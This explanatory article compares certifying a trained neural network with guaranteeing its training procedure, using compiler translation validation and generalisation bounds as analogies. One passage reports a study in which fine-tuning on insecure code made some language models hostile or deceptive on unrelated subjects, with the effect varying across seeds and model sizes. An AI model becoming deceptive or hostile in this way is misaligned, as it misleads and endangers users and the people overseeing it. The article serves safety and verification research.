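# Certifying the trained model rather than the training process

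## What is the difference between certifying a training procedure and certifying a trained model?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Developers set up a process, called training, that finds weights which work well on examples. Someone who wants assurance about the result (that it reliably recognises tumours, say, or never helps with a crime) can seek a guarantee about the training process or check the finished network. A guarantee about the process would apply to every network it produces, including those not yet trained, while a check covers only the network checked. Engineers have the same choice with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They can prove a compiler correct or check each program it produces, a practice called translation validation.

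### Training and its product

A network that sorts photographs of road signs, for example, starts with random weights and gives useless answers. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines these first weights and usually also the order of the training examples. The developer supplies data (photographs with their correct labels) and a loss, a formula that gives a larger number the further the network's answer is from the correct label. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, and the final weights make up the model. Language models go through several such stages, first on large amounts of text and later on conversations and tasks.

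Training code doesn't specify what any weight should be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says AI assistants "aren't programmed like normal software". There are small-scale exceptions. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of fifteen small networks from plain-language descriptions, with no data and no training, and then certified the networks one at a time. Twelve proved exact on every input in a stated domain. But even these written weights had to be checked. One of the twelve, which computes the day of the week, was at first a day off on every date because the language model had recalled a constant as 4 instead of 5.

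A training procedure is the whole process that turns data, code, settings and a random seed into a trained model. The definition covers every stage because a single stage determines little about the resulting model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning (late training meant to instil good behaviour) can adopt different values, depending on documents they trained on beforehand. Later training can also remove the effects of earlier training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

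A trained model is one particular network that a training procedure has produced. Its weights define it, along with the settings people run it under when those matter.

### Specifications, checks and false passes

A specification is a precise statement of the property a model must have. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form for networks, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output:

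for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

For the road-sign network, P might be "no pixel of x differs from this photograph of a stop sign by more than 1%", and Q "the answer is *stop*". Important AI safety properties, such as not deceiving users, have no agreed statement of this kind.

A check is a method that examines one trained model and returns pass, fail or undecided for a stated property. It is sound if it never passes a model that lacks the property, and complete if, given enough time, it passes every model that has it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the terms in much the same way for verification algorithms. A check can trivially be sound by passing nothing, or complete by passing everything. Many practical tools are sound but not complete. They compute outer bounds on what the network can output, and when the bounds are too loose to give an answer, they end in what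 *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, even though the property may hold.

For safety, the more serious error is usually a false pass, where a model passes the check but lacks the required property. A sound check rules out false passes for the property as written, while a statistical test can only make them improbable.

### The risk of a model and the risk of a procedure

Researchers often write that a method "performs well" and support the statement with a test of one model the method produced. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that this runs two questions together, and they give each its own quantity. Let f be a trained model and (X, Y) a new case, where X is the input and Y the correct answer, and let ℓ measure how bad the answer f(X) is. The risk of the model is its expected loss on a new case:

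R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the rate at which f fails. Now let A be a training procedure, D a random training set of a given size and ξ a random seed, so that A(D, ξ) is the model that comes out. The risk of the procedure is the average of the model's risk over training sets and seeds:

R(A) = E[ R(A(D, ξ)) ].

In the formula for R(f) the model stands still and only the new case varies. In the formula for R(A) the model varies too.

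A researcher who proposes a training method needs R(A), because other people will run the method on other data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) therefore takes R(A) as the target when benchmarks compare learning algorithms. Someone about to deploy f needs R(f). According to Luo and Barber, who prove a limit on what experiments can establish about R(A), R(f) is also much easier to estimate.

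A made-up example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that nineteen times in twenty a procedure yields a model that fails on 0.1% of cases, and once in twenty a model that fails on 20% of cases. The procedure's risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.095%,

or about 1.1%. If the requirement is an average failure rate of at most 2%, the procedure meets it comfortably. Yet none of its models fails at a rate anywhere near 1.1%. Most are ten times better than that, and one in twenty exceeds the limit tenfold and is unfit for use. A developer who trains once and trusts the average has a 5% chance of deploying the unfit one. Testing the model itself would settle the matter quickly here: the chance that the bad model gets through 100 independent new cases without a failure is 0.8¹⁰⁰, about one in five billion.

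Conversely, a procedure too risky to certify can still produce a good model. If the proportions are swapped, so that nineteen models in twenty are bad, the procedure's risk rises to about 19%. The twentieth model is still as good as any in the original example, and a developer who can identify it has no reason to discard it.

One could require more than a good average from the procedure by limiting the probability that it yields an unfit model. In the example that probability is 5%, which would fail any strict limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to establish a limit of this kind. It proposes a way to train a system that only makes predictions, and proves that the probability of obtaining a dangerous one is small, under assumptions about the course of training and the rarity of dangerous models. This is more useful to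 a cautious developer than an average, but it still describes what the procedure tends to produce and adds no information specific to the model it produced.

Real models do vary in this way, though less neatly. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy hardly varied, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each of 100 images, they then had a verifier, a program that searches for proofs about networks, try to prove that no change to the image below a set size could alter a network's answer. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Le and Cao stopped each run once accuracy reached 99.4%, which by itself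 keeps the accuracies close together. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so a low score may mean that a network is hard to analyse rather than fragile. On a second task, spotting frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Even so, someone who knew only the training procedure and the accuracy could not have told which digit networks would score well with the verifier.

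Differences between models can also stay hidden until the inputs change. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The training data were equally consistent with two rules, one requiring as many opening as closing parentheses and the other also requiring them to nest properly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, such as ")(", some models followed one rule, some followed the other, and a few classified strings by the first symbol alone. Which rule a model followed depended most on the number of layers and a setting that penalises large weights, but also on the seed.

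### Failing rarely and never failing

R(f) and R(A) are both averages over cases, so they can support the claim that a system rarely fails on cases like those averaged. A worst-case claim is that the system never fails on any input in a stated region. Le and Cao's verifier tries to prove a worst-case property, which covers every image within a certain distance of the original, regardless of how likely the image is. A correctness proof for a compiler is also worst-case, since it covers every program the compiler will ever translate, but it is about a procedure.

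The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events. A model that fails on 0.1% of cases fails about a thousand times in a million uses, and the average does not show whether those failures are harmless or were caused by an attacker who has found a weak spot. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that making individual failures rare is not enough to count the alignment problem as solved in practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would treat any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. It cites the precedent of aviation, where the target is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers use that figure as a goal for the safety argument and do not claim to have measured it.

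This standard is too strict for some uses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that being correct most of the time can be enough if a small number of the system's actions cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The argument then requires both a low error rate and a setting where errors do little harm, and only the error rate is a property of the model.

Worst-case claims are limited too, because they apply only within a specified region. One network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified computes shortest paths and is exact for distances up to 4,096. For any longer distance, it returns 4,096 without warning. If a model never fails inside a region, its overall failure rate is at most the probability that an input falls outside it, so a proof about a region that real inputs seldom enter is of little practical use.

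### Why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the field's work is on training methods, and the support for a method comes from theory, experiments on smaller models, or earlier training runs. The question before a release is whether one particular model acts as intended.

A theoretical guarantee about a training procedure applies to a trained model only if the theory's assumptions held when the model was trained. The proposal by Bengio and colleagues lists requirements for the step that prepares the training data but gives no finished algorithm for it, so a developer would have to establish that an actual run met those requirements.

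Results from small models have to carry over to large ones, and sometimes they do not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on computer code with security flaws, which can make a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. They used two seeds per model and compared each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned on secure code. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three with only one. The seeds differed partly in the size of the effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant. The two models that showed the effect with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights each, so a developer who had tried the same fine-tuning only on an 8-billion-weight model would have had little reason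 to worry.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, before the bad behaviour appears, but the right stopping point differed between training runs. For the model Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. They found these points by testing copies of each model saved during training, so even this fix to the procedure relied on checking particular models.

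Guarantees about training are still useful because a check on a finished model comes after the developer has paid to train it and, if the model is dangerous, after it already exists. Each new model also needs its own check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's work on model internals needs both to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. How much a developer needs to anticipate the effects of training depends on how good the checks on individual models are.

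Four kinds of check on trained models are in use or under development. Network verification proves by computation that a network meets a specification for every input in a stated region, so it supports worst-case claims. A held-out test measures a fixed model on data that was not used to produce or choose it. Conformal prediction uses such data to turn a model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Both held-out tests and conformal prediction support claims about averages. An interpretability audit looks for undesired goals or behaviour in a model, using the model's internals and other evidence, and its findings may not support either worst-case or average claims.

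## How do compiler engineers check the output instead of the compiler?

A compiler turns source code, such as a C program, into machine instructions in stages called passes. The passes should preserve the program's meaning, however much they change its code. Early passes turn the text into an intermediate representation, a simpler language the compiler uses internally. Optimisation passes then rewrite the program to run faster, for instance by removing calculations with unused results or moving work out of a loop. The last passes choose the machine instructions and decide which values to keep in the processor's registers.

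A miscompilation is a compiler error that changes a program's meaning. It is hard to spot because the source code looks right and the compiler usually gives no warning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a version of GCC, the GNU project's C compiler, that shipped with Ubuntu Linux and compiled a tiny function so that 1 came out greater than 255. They looked for such errors with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version printed a different number from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled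 others.

Such errors matter most to people who have proved something about their source code. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, points out that a compiler bug can invalidate all of those guarantees, since the processor never runs the source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) raises a newer version of the problem for zkVMs, which run a program and issue a cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. The proof concerns the compiled program, so after a miscompilation it can be valid even though the program that ran behaves differently from the source code.

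Engineers of safety-critical systems often keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product. They do this because they know that version's faults and how to work around them, not because they believe it is correct, according to *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025).

### Proving the compiler correct

The best-known attempt to do better is CompCert, a C compiler that Leroy and others built together with a proof of its correctness. Leroy treats the compiler as a function Comp that takes a source program S and returns either a compiled program, written OK(C), or an error. The theorem has this form:

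for all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C.

The symbol ≈ stands for preservation of meaning. For CompCert, this means that if the source program S never performs an undefined operation, any observable behavior of the compiled program C is one that S could have had. Observable behavior includes inputs, outputs and whether the program stops, but not its internal workings. The converse need not hold, because the C language lets the compiler make some choices, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

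This worst-case guarantee does not ensure that the compiler will succeed. As Leroy notes, a compiler that returned an error for every program would satisfy the theorem. He leaves it to testing to establish whether CompCert compiles the programs people care about.

Leroy wrote most of the compiler in the language of Coq, a proof assistant (software that helps people write proofs and checks every step). The back end, which turns a simple intermediate language into machine instructions, took about 37,000 lines and two person-years. The verification was about six times as long as the compiler code it covered. By 2018 the whole project had grown to around 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024). In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those from GCC at its second optimisation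 level.

Yang and colleagues then tested CompCert in the same way as the other compilers. They found six miscompilation bugs in its front end, which processes the C source and at that time included code without a proof. They also found that CompCert sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the space available, a mistake caught by the assembler, the next tool in the chain. The proof was valid, but it relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the size limit. After about six years of processor time, they had found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, although every other compiler had bugs there.

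The errors that random testing found were in code the proof did not cover and in an assumption it relied on. Random tests cannot show that no bugs remain, but this is strong evidence that the proof worked. Leroy names another such assumption, that memory is unlimited. A compiled program can need more stack memory than its source suggests, so it can fail even when the theorem implies that it works.

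### Checking each compilation

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that proofs of this kind tend to discourage changes to a compiler, because any change, however small, means redoing the proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), they proposed instead an automatic check after each run that compares the output with the input and ignores how the compiler got from one to the other. They worked it out for a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C.

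One example is a SIGNAL program that reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The SIGNAL program produces each output in a single step, but the C version takes several. It tests whether the count has reached 1, reads a new number or subtracts 1 from the old one, writes the result and stores it for the next round. Because the two programs are in different languages and take different numbers of steps, comparing them line by line would be useless.

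The validator first translates both programs into a common semantics, in which each program is represented by a set of variables, a condition on the starting state and a formula that relates each state to the states that may follow it.

Checking the output also requires a definition of "correct implementation", and Pnueli and colleagues use refinement. They look at the C program's variables at only one point in its main loop, just after it has computed an output. The C program refines the SIGNAL program if the SIGNAL program could have produced every sequence of values that can appear at that point.

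These sequences never end, so the validator cannot compare them value by value. Instead, it uses induction to prove that the programs agree forever. It needs a mapping that assigns a SIGNAL state to each state of the C program. It then has to show that every starting state of the C program maps to a permitted SIGNAL starting state, and that every step of the C program maps to a permitted SIGNAL step or to one in which nothing happens.

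No algorithm can find such a mapping for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because their compiler always produces a loop with the same steps in the same order: it works out which inputs are due, reads them, calculates, writes and updates.

Finally, the work is split between two programs, an analyser and a proof checker. The analyser searches for the proof. If it succeeds, it writes the proof out in full and passes it to the checker. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a run in which the source and compiled programs behave differently. The analyser can be as complicated as it needs to be, because a mistake in it leads at worst to a bad proof, which the checker rejects. Only the checker has to be right, and Pnueli and colleagues wanted it simple enough for a person to verify more or less by reading it.

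### A worked example

Suppose that an optimiser meets the expression (x*2)/2, where x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, and replaces it with x. In school arithmetic the two are equal. But a 32-bit integer can only hold values from 0 to 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap round to 0 and continue from there. A modern validator turns the question into a search for an input on which the two expressions differ:

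is there an x with 0 ≤ x < 2³² such that ((2x mod 2³²) / 2) ≠ x?

The validator uses a solver, a program that either finds an x for which the original code and its replacement give different results or proves that none exists. Suppose the solver returns, say, x = 2³¹. The original code doubles it to 2³², which wraps round to 0, and then halves that to get 0. The replacement gives 2³¹. The validator rejects the change and reports this x as a counterexample.

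Every x from 2³¹ upwards is a counterexample. That is half of all possible inputs, but a test suite that tried only numbers below two billion would have found nothing wrong. If the optimiser had instead replaced the expression with code that sets the top bit of x to 0, the solver would have proved that no counterexample exists, because doubling and then halving a 32-bit number has the same effect.

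If x is a signed integer in C, a compiler can correctly replace x*2/2 with x. When x*2 fits, halving it gives x. When it doesn't fit, the C standard makes the overflow undefined behaviour, so the program may do anything, including return x. This is why validators test for refinement rather than equality. Under the rule given in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the compiled program must return the same value as the source program where the source's result is well defined, and may do anything where the source's behaviour is undefined. The paper adds an intermediate rule for invalid values that cause no trouble until the program depends on them. The same rewrite can be right or wrong depending on the exact rules of the source language, so a validator needs an accurate version of those rules.

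### Validators for working compilers

The SIGNAL compiler did no optimisation, but *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) showed that the same idea could work for GCC, which does a great deal. Necula's validator compares the intermediate representation before and after each pass. For every stretch of code without branches, it works out a formula for the results in terms of the starting values. Two stretches that differ only in the order of independent instructions, or in which registers they use, often yield the same formula. The validator then tentatively matches branches in the new code to branches in the old, collects the equations that must hold if the match is right, and tries to solve them. The validator is 10,500 lines long, about the size of a single GCC pass.

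Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC (version 2.91, with 5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (version 2.2, with 2,627 functions). On GCC, it left only 0.01% of the equations unsolved for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions, but 3.5% for the pass that removes repeated calculations. Each unsolved equation makes the validator report an error, and a person must then check whether the compiler is at fault. A typical pass over GCC produced about 270 equations per function, so even a small percentage of unsolved equations can affect many functions. For some optimisations, about 10% of functions set off a false alarm. Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it.

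Necula tested the validator on an older version of GCC, using programs known to trigger two bugs, and it exposed both. In one case it also raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines, and he concluded that the tool would not be practical until he had reduced the number of false alarms. A test on two known bugs gives little indication of how many unknown ones the validator would find. The validator also has to use the same rules about arithmetic and memory as the compiler, so if one of those rules is wrong, it can accept an incorrect program.

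Current validators have far fewer false alarms but often produce no result. The leading one is Alive2, which checks optimisations in LLVM, the compiler framework behind much of the software on Android and Apple phones. *Alive2 Part 2* (Lopes and Regehr) describes a plugin that verifies the optimisations LLVM has just run. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) aimed for a tool with no false alarms and no need for human help. To keep each check practical, they limited its time and memory and had Alive2 follow loops for only a fixed number of iterations. Alive2 can therefore miss an error that first appears in a later iteration.

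Berger and colleagues extended Alive2 to check the translation of LLVM's intermediate representation into 64-bit ARM instructions. Their tool translates the ARM code back into the intermediate representation and uses Alive2 to check whether the result refines the original. The tool found 45 previously unknown miscompilation bugs. In one, the source program replaced a byte at a variable position in a 16-byte block. If the position was above 15, the language allowed the result to be a useless block. The compiled code instead wrote the byte to memory beyond the block, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Ordinary tests could easily miss this bug because the program works normally for every valid position. LLVM's developers have fixed it.

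Berger and colleagues also measured how often their tool gives a definite answer. With a limit of ten minutes per function, it ran out of time on 3.1% of 232,981 functions from LLVM's own test suite and 40% of 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs. Other SPEC functions used features the tool does not support. The tool often leaves code like the SPEC programs undecided. These programs are closer to what people actually compile, with longer functions and more complicated use of memory.

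Some of the undecided cases look trivial. When Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 the statement that (x/y)*y is never greater than x, for unsigned 32-bit integers, it had found no proof after two hours. Their own system, Trivet, proved it in under six minutes by having a language model write the proof for Lean, another proof assistant. Across 148 changes to LLVM code, Trivet proved all 74 valid changes correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The language model's mistakes cannot lead to a false verdict, because Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, must accept every proof. Pnueli and colleagues proposed this division of labour between analyser and checker in 1998, but Trivet's analyser is far more capable. However, Trivet is slower than Alive2 on easy cases, and so far it handles only integer instructions and one simple kind of loop.

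### Proving the validator correct

A validator is itself a program and can have bugs. Leroy describes a hybrid of the two approaches, in which the compiler has no proof but the validator does. Let Validate(S, C) be the validator's verdict on source program S and compiled program C. The validator counts as verified if someone has proved that

for all S and C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C.

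The unproved compiler and the proved validator can be combined into one package. The package compiles the source program S, runs the validator on the result, and delivers the compiled program C if the validator accepts it. Otherwise it reports an error. Leroy proves that this package is a verified compiler in the same sense as CompCert. The proof takes one line because the package only delivers programs that the validator has accepted.

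Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy built validators of this kind for two advanced optimisations, one that reorders instructions and one that moves calculations to where the program will repeat them less often. Unproved code decides what to move, and a validator proved correct in Coq checks the result. The proofs are relatively simple because they don't cover how the optimiser makes its choices. Developers can therefore change how it chooses without changing the proof, which removes the objection that Pnueli and colleagues had raised. CompCert uses the same technique for assigning values to registers.

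So checking each output can guarantee in advance that the whole procedure will accept only correct outputs on every future run, though it doesn't guarantee that any will pass.

How much of the output passes depends heavily on how the compiler optimises the code. One team checked GCC's output for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 9,500 lines whose C code had already been proved correct. The Hasp Project reports that almost everything passed at GCC's first optimisation level, and the check took an hour. At the second level, only about 55% passed, and the check took four and a half hours.

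### Why it works for compilers

Translation validation owes its success to six conditions that compilers happen to meet, some of them only approximately.

The source program serves as the specification. It determines what the compiled program may do on every possible input, and the programmer has to write it anyway. Defining the language precisely is hard, but once done, the definition applies to every program in that language. The validator does not check whether the source program does what its author wanted, so a faithful translation of a bug passes.

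The proof is automatic because developers compile their programs many times a day, and nobody could write a new proof by hand each time. Automation is feasible because compilers change programs in limited and familiar ways, and because the validator can check each pass separately. If every pass produces a refinement of its input, then the final output is a refinement of the original program.

The trusted base, everything that must be right for a passed check to be reliable, is small. Necula's validator was about a tenth of the size of the compiler, and a proof checker can be much smaller still. Getting the trusted base right takes deliberate effort. Berger and colleagues wrote 8,100 lines by hand to describe ARM instructions, and testing revealed many bugs in them. A second version, derived mechanically from ARM's official specification, had very few.

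If an optimisation fails the check, the compiler can keep the code as it was before, and the user gets a correct program that runs a little slower. The same fallback works when the checker times out or rejects a correct optimisation.

The compiled program is a file that does nothing until someone runs it, so the validator can spend any amount of time checking it before then.

Compiler developers fix the bugs that validators find by working out what went wrong, not by adjusting the compiler until its output passes. With a sound validator and a complete specification, even blind adjustment would be harmless, because only correct programs could pass. But real validators have gaps, such as Alive2's, which checks only the early iterations of loops. If someone changed a compiler at random until Alive2 reported no more errors, the remaining errors could well be in the later iterations.

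In machine learning, the training procedure corresponds to the compiler, the trained model to the compiled program, and a check on the model to the validator. The six conditions are not guaranteed to hold for networks, so each has to be examined separately. It is unclear what would serve as the source program, because training code does not specify the weights and many safety properties have no agreed statement. Proofs about networks may be too hard to find automatically, and the software that produces them may be too large to trust unless small proof checkers can confirm the results. A developer whose model fails the check may have no safe version to fall back on. A model may also be able to act before the check is finished, for example if it uses tools during training. Developers routinely retrain models that fail a test, which changes how much evidence a later pass provides.

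## What can be guaranteed about a training procedure?

CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler will ever translate. A theorem of the same kind about a training procedure A would cover every model it can return. For a training set D, a random seed ξ and a specification S, it would have this form:

for all D and ξ, the model A(D, ξ) satisfies S.

No useful procedure could meet this as it stands, because D might be a set of photographs in which every stop sign has the wrong label. A realistic theorem has to assume something about the data, usually that the training cases and the later cases come from the same source, and allow a small probability of failure. The guarantees researchers have obtained are weaker still. Some cover only the training software. Others limit a model's average error, or rely on running the procedure many times and measuring the results.

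### Whether the software does what its mathematics says

An error in training code rarely causes a crash. It may make the network learn slowly or badly, but noisy data or a poor choice of settings can do the same, so the error can go unnoticed for years. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, set out to exclude such errors by proof. They wrote a training system, Certigrad, in the proof assistant Lean. Its main theorem is about the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the effect of a slight change in each weight on the loss. Some networks make random choices as they run, so the computer can only sample the gradient. The theorem states that the samples are right on average:

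E[sampled gradient] = gradient of E[loss].

Trying to prove code correct can expose mistakes in it. Suppose a programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean computes the true derivative and leaves the programmer to prove that 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This equation is false, and its right-hand side is the correct derivative. Selsam and colleagues found two real errors this way in a faster version of their main algorithm while proving it correct. They then trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. It learned as well as the same network did in TensorFlow, a standard training system, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer.

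The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round them. Certigrad also leaves its matrix arithmetic to a fast library that has not been proved correct. The precision assumption and the library are both part of the trusted base, like CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor.

An approach that takes less work is to write the training software twice and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned a language model with about 600 million weights on 168,574 medical examination questions and answers. They did this once in PyTorch, the usual framework, and once in their own framework, which shares no code with PyTorch. Before training, the two versions gave the same loss to six decimal places. At 42 points during training, the losses on held-out text differed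 by 0.134% on average.

The comparison also uncovered 17 faults. Two arithmetic errors had together changed the held-out loss by 0.0003. The layout of the training text did not match the chat format the model had already been trained on, and this mistake had changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much, while every training statistic looked healthy. A proof like Certigrad's would not have caught it, because the gradients were correct for the text the model received. It is unclear how impressive the 0.134% agreement is, since Tran and Dang used a single seed and did not measure how much two runs of the same software differ.

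Neither kind of evidence describes how the trained model behaves. If the labels are wrong, Certigrad correctly computes the gradient for those labels, and two faithful implementations agree on the same bad result. A correct gradient also determines only the direction of the next step, while the model's behaviour depends on where thousands of steps end. Even close agreement in loss does not rule out differences, because two different models can have the same average loss, as Tran and Dang point out. Running the code faithfully, which is all a compiler has to do, therefore does not guarantee a model that anyone wants.

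### Theorems that limit the error of the result

Learning theory comes closer to the model's behaviour, because it studies how much worse a model can do on new cases than on those it trained on. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a single model h is chosen before anyone has seen the data, the probability that its average loss on n independent cases falls more than t below its true risk R(h) is at most e^(−2nt²). But training uses the data to choose the model, so it may well choose one whose average loss on those cases is lower than its true risk.

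A uniform bound gets round this by covering all possible models at once. Before seeing the data, give each model h a binary code of L(h) bits, such that no code is the beginning of another. Then divide a small failure probability δ among the models, with a share of δ × 2^(−L(h)) for model h. For codes of this kind the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the share of h and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

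R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where R̂(h) is its average loss on the training cases. Since this holds for every model, it holds for whichever one the procedure returns.

For large networks the result is usually worthless. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. With a million training cases, the square root comes to about 74, so the theorem guarantees only an error rate below 7,400%, which researchers call a vacuous bound. To bring the square root down to 0.05 with δ = 5%, someone would have to describe the network in about 7,200 bits, about the length of 150 words of text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a tighter bound, without the square root, for models that make no training errors. The same 7,200 bits would then limit the error rate to 0.5%.

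Older measures of complexity have the same problem, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes largely to the very large number of weights. The bound has to hold for every network the weights could express, including many that training would never find.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise the argument. The analyst spreads probability over the possible models before seeing the data, and the penalty depends on how improbable the chosen model was. The shares 2^(−L(h)) are one way to spread the probability, and with them a shorter description gives a tighter bound. Much recent progress has come from compressing models better. Another advance was to count tokens, the word fragments that language models process, instead of whole documents, which greatly increases n. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) used this approach in *Unlocking Tokens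 as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* to obtain non-vacuous bounds for a model with 70 billion weights.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a typical calculation for a model with 20 training tokens per weight, compressed to 3 bits per weight. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the bound adds 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7 equally likely tokens. At 3.8 the number is about 45, and for blind guessing it is the whole vocabulary of 50,000. The bound therefore guarantees better predictions than blind guessing, but it would also hold for a much worse model than the one people use. It also covers only next-token prediction, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of generated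 text may matter more.

The best bounds for language-model pretraining come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. In their scheme, a student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data picks the ones the student learns from. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and random seed can rebuild it from a list of the teacher's picks. That list is short when the two models mostly agree, however many weights they have. The bounds get tighter as models grow, and they are tighter than those from 4-bit compression, even assuming the compression does no harm. But they apply to the student, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier work, whose guarantees hold for a compressed model but may not hold for the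 original.

Fine-tuning is easier to bound because only the change to the model needs a description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adapts five existing safety judges, models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adaptation takes 80 bits. In the simple formula above, 80 bits add about one percentage point to the error bound with the 300,567 examples of the BeaverTails dataset, and about 20 points with the 792 examples of another dataset. On BeaverTails, the paper's own tighter formula certified error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, produced judges with error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points lower on test data, but their bounds were all vacuous.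 The developer therefore has to choose between the more accurate judge and the one with a guarantee, and even the lowest certified rate is high for a safety filter.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) guarantee an accuracy within 6–11% of what they measured for models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring, such as mathematics and programming. They also point out that the bound depends on the finished model and not on the procedure that produced it, which changes what all these bounds can be used for. They therefore train a large model and copy its skills into a tiny adaptation, so that the penalty in the bound applies only to the copy. Lamb and colleagues likewise assume nothing about the learning algorithm.

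So these theorems predict very little about a training run that has not happened yet. R̂(h) and L(h) are known only after training, and the formula then gives a limit for one particular model. In practice, such a bound is a check on the trained model that uses the training data as evidence. The alternative is a test on held-out data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from such a test. But bounds don't require the developer to set any data aside, which matters when labelled examples are scarce.

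### Testing the procedure by running it again

A developer who cannot prove anything about a training procedure can still run it repeatedly and see what it produces. Luo and Barber worked out how much this can establish. They distinguish EvaluateAlg, the question about the procedure's risk, R(A), from EvaluateModel, the question about one model's risk, R(f).

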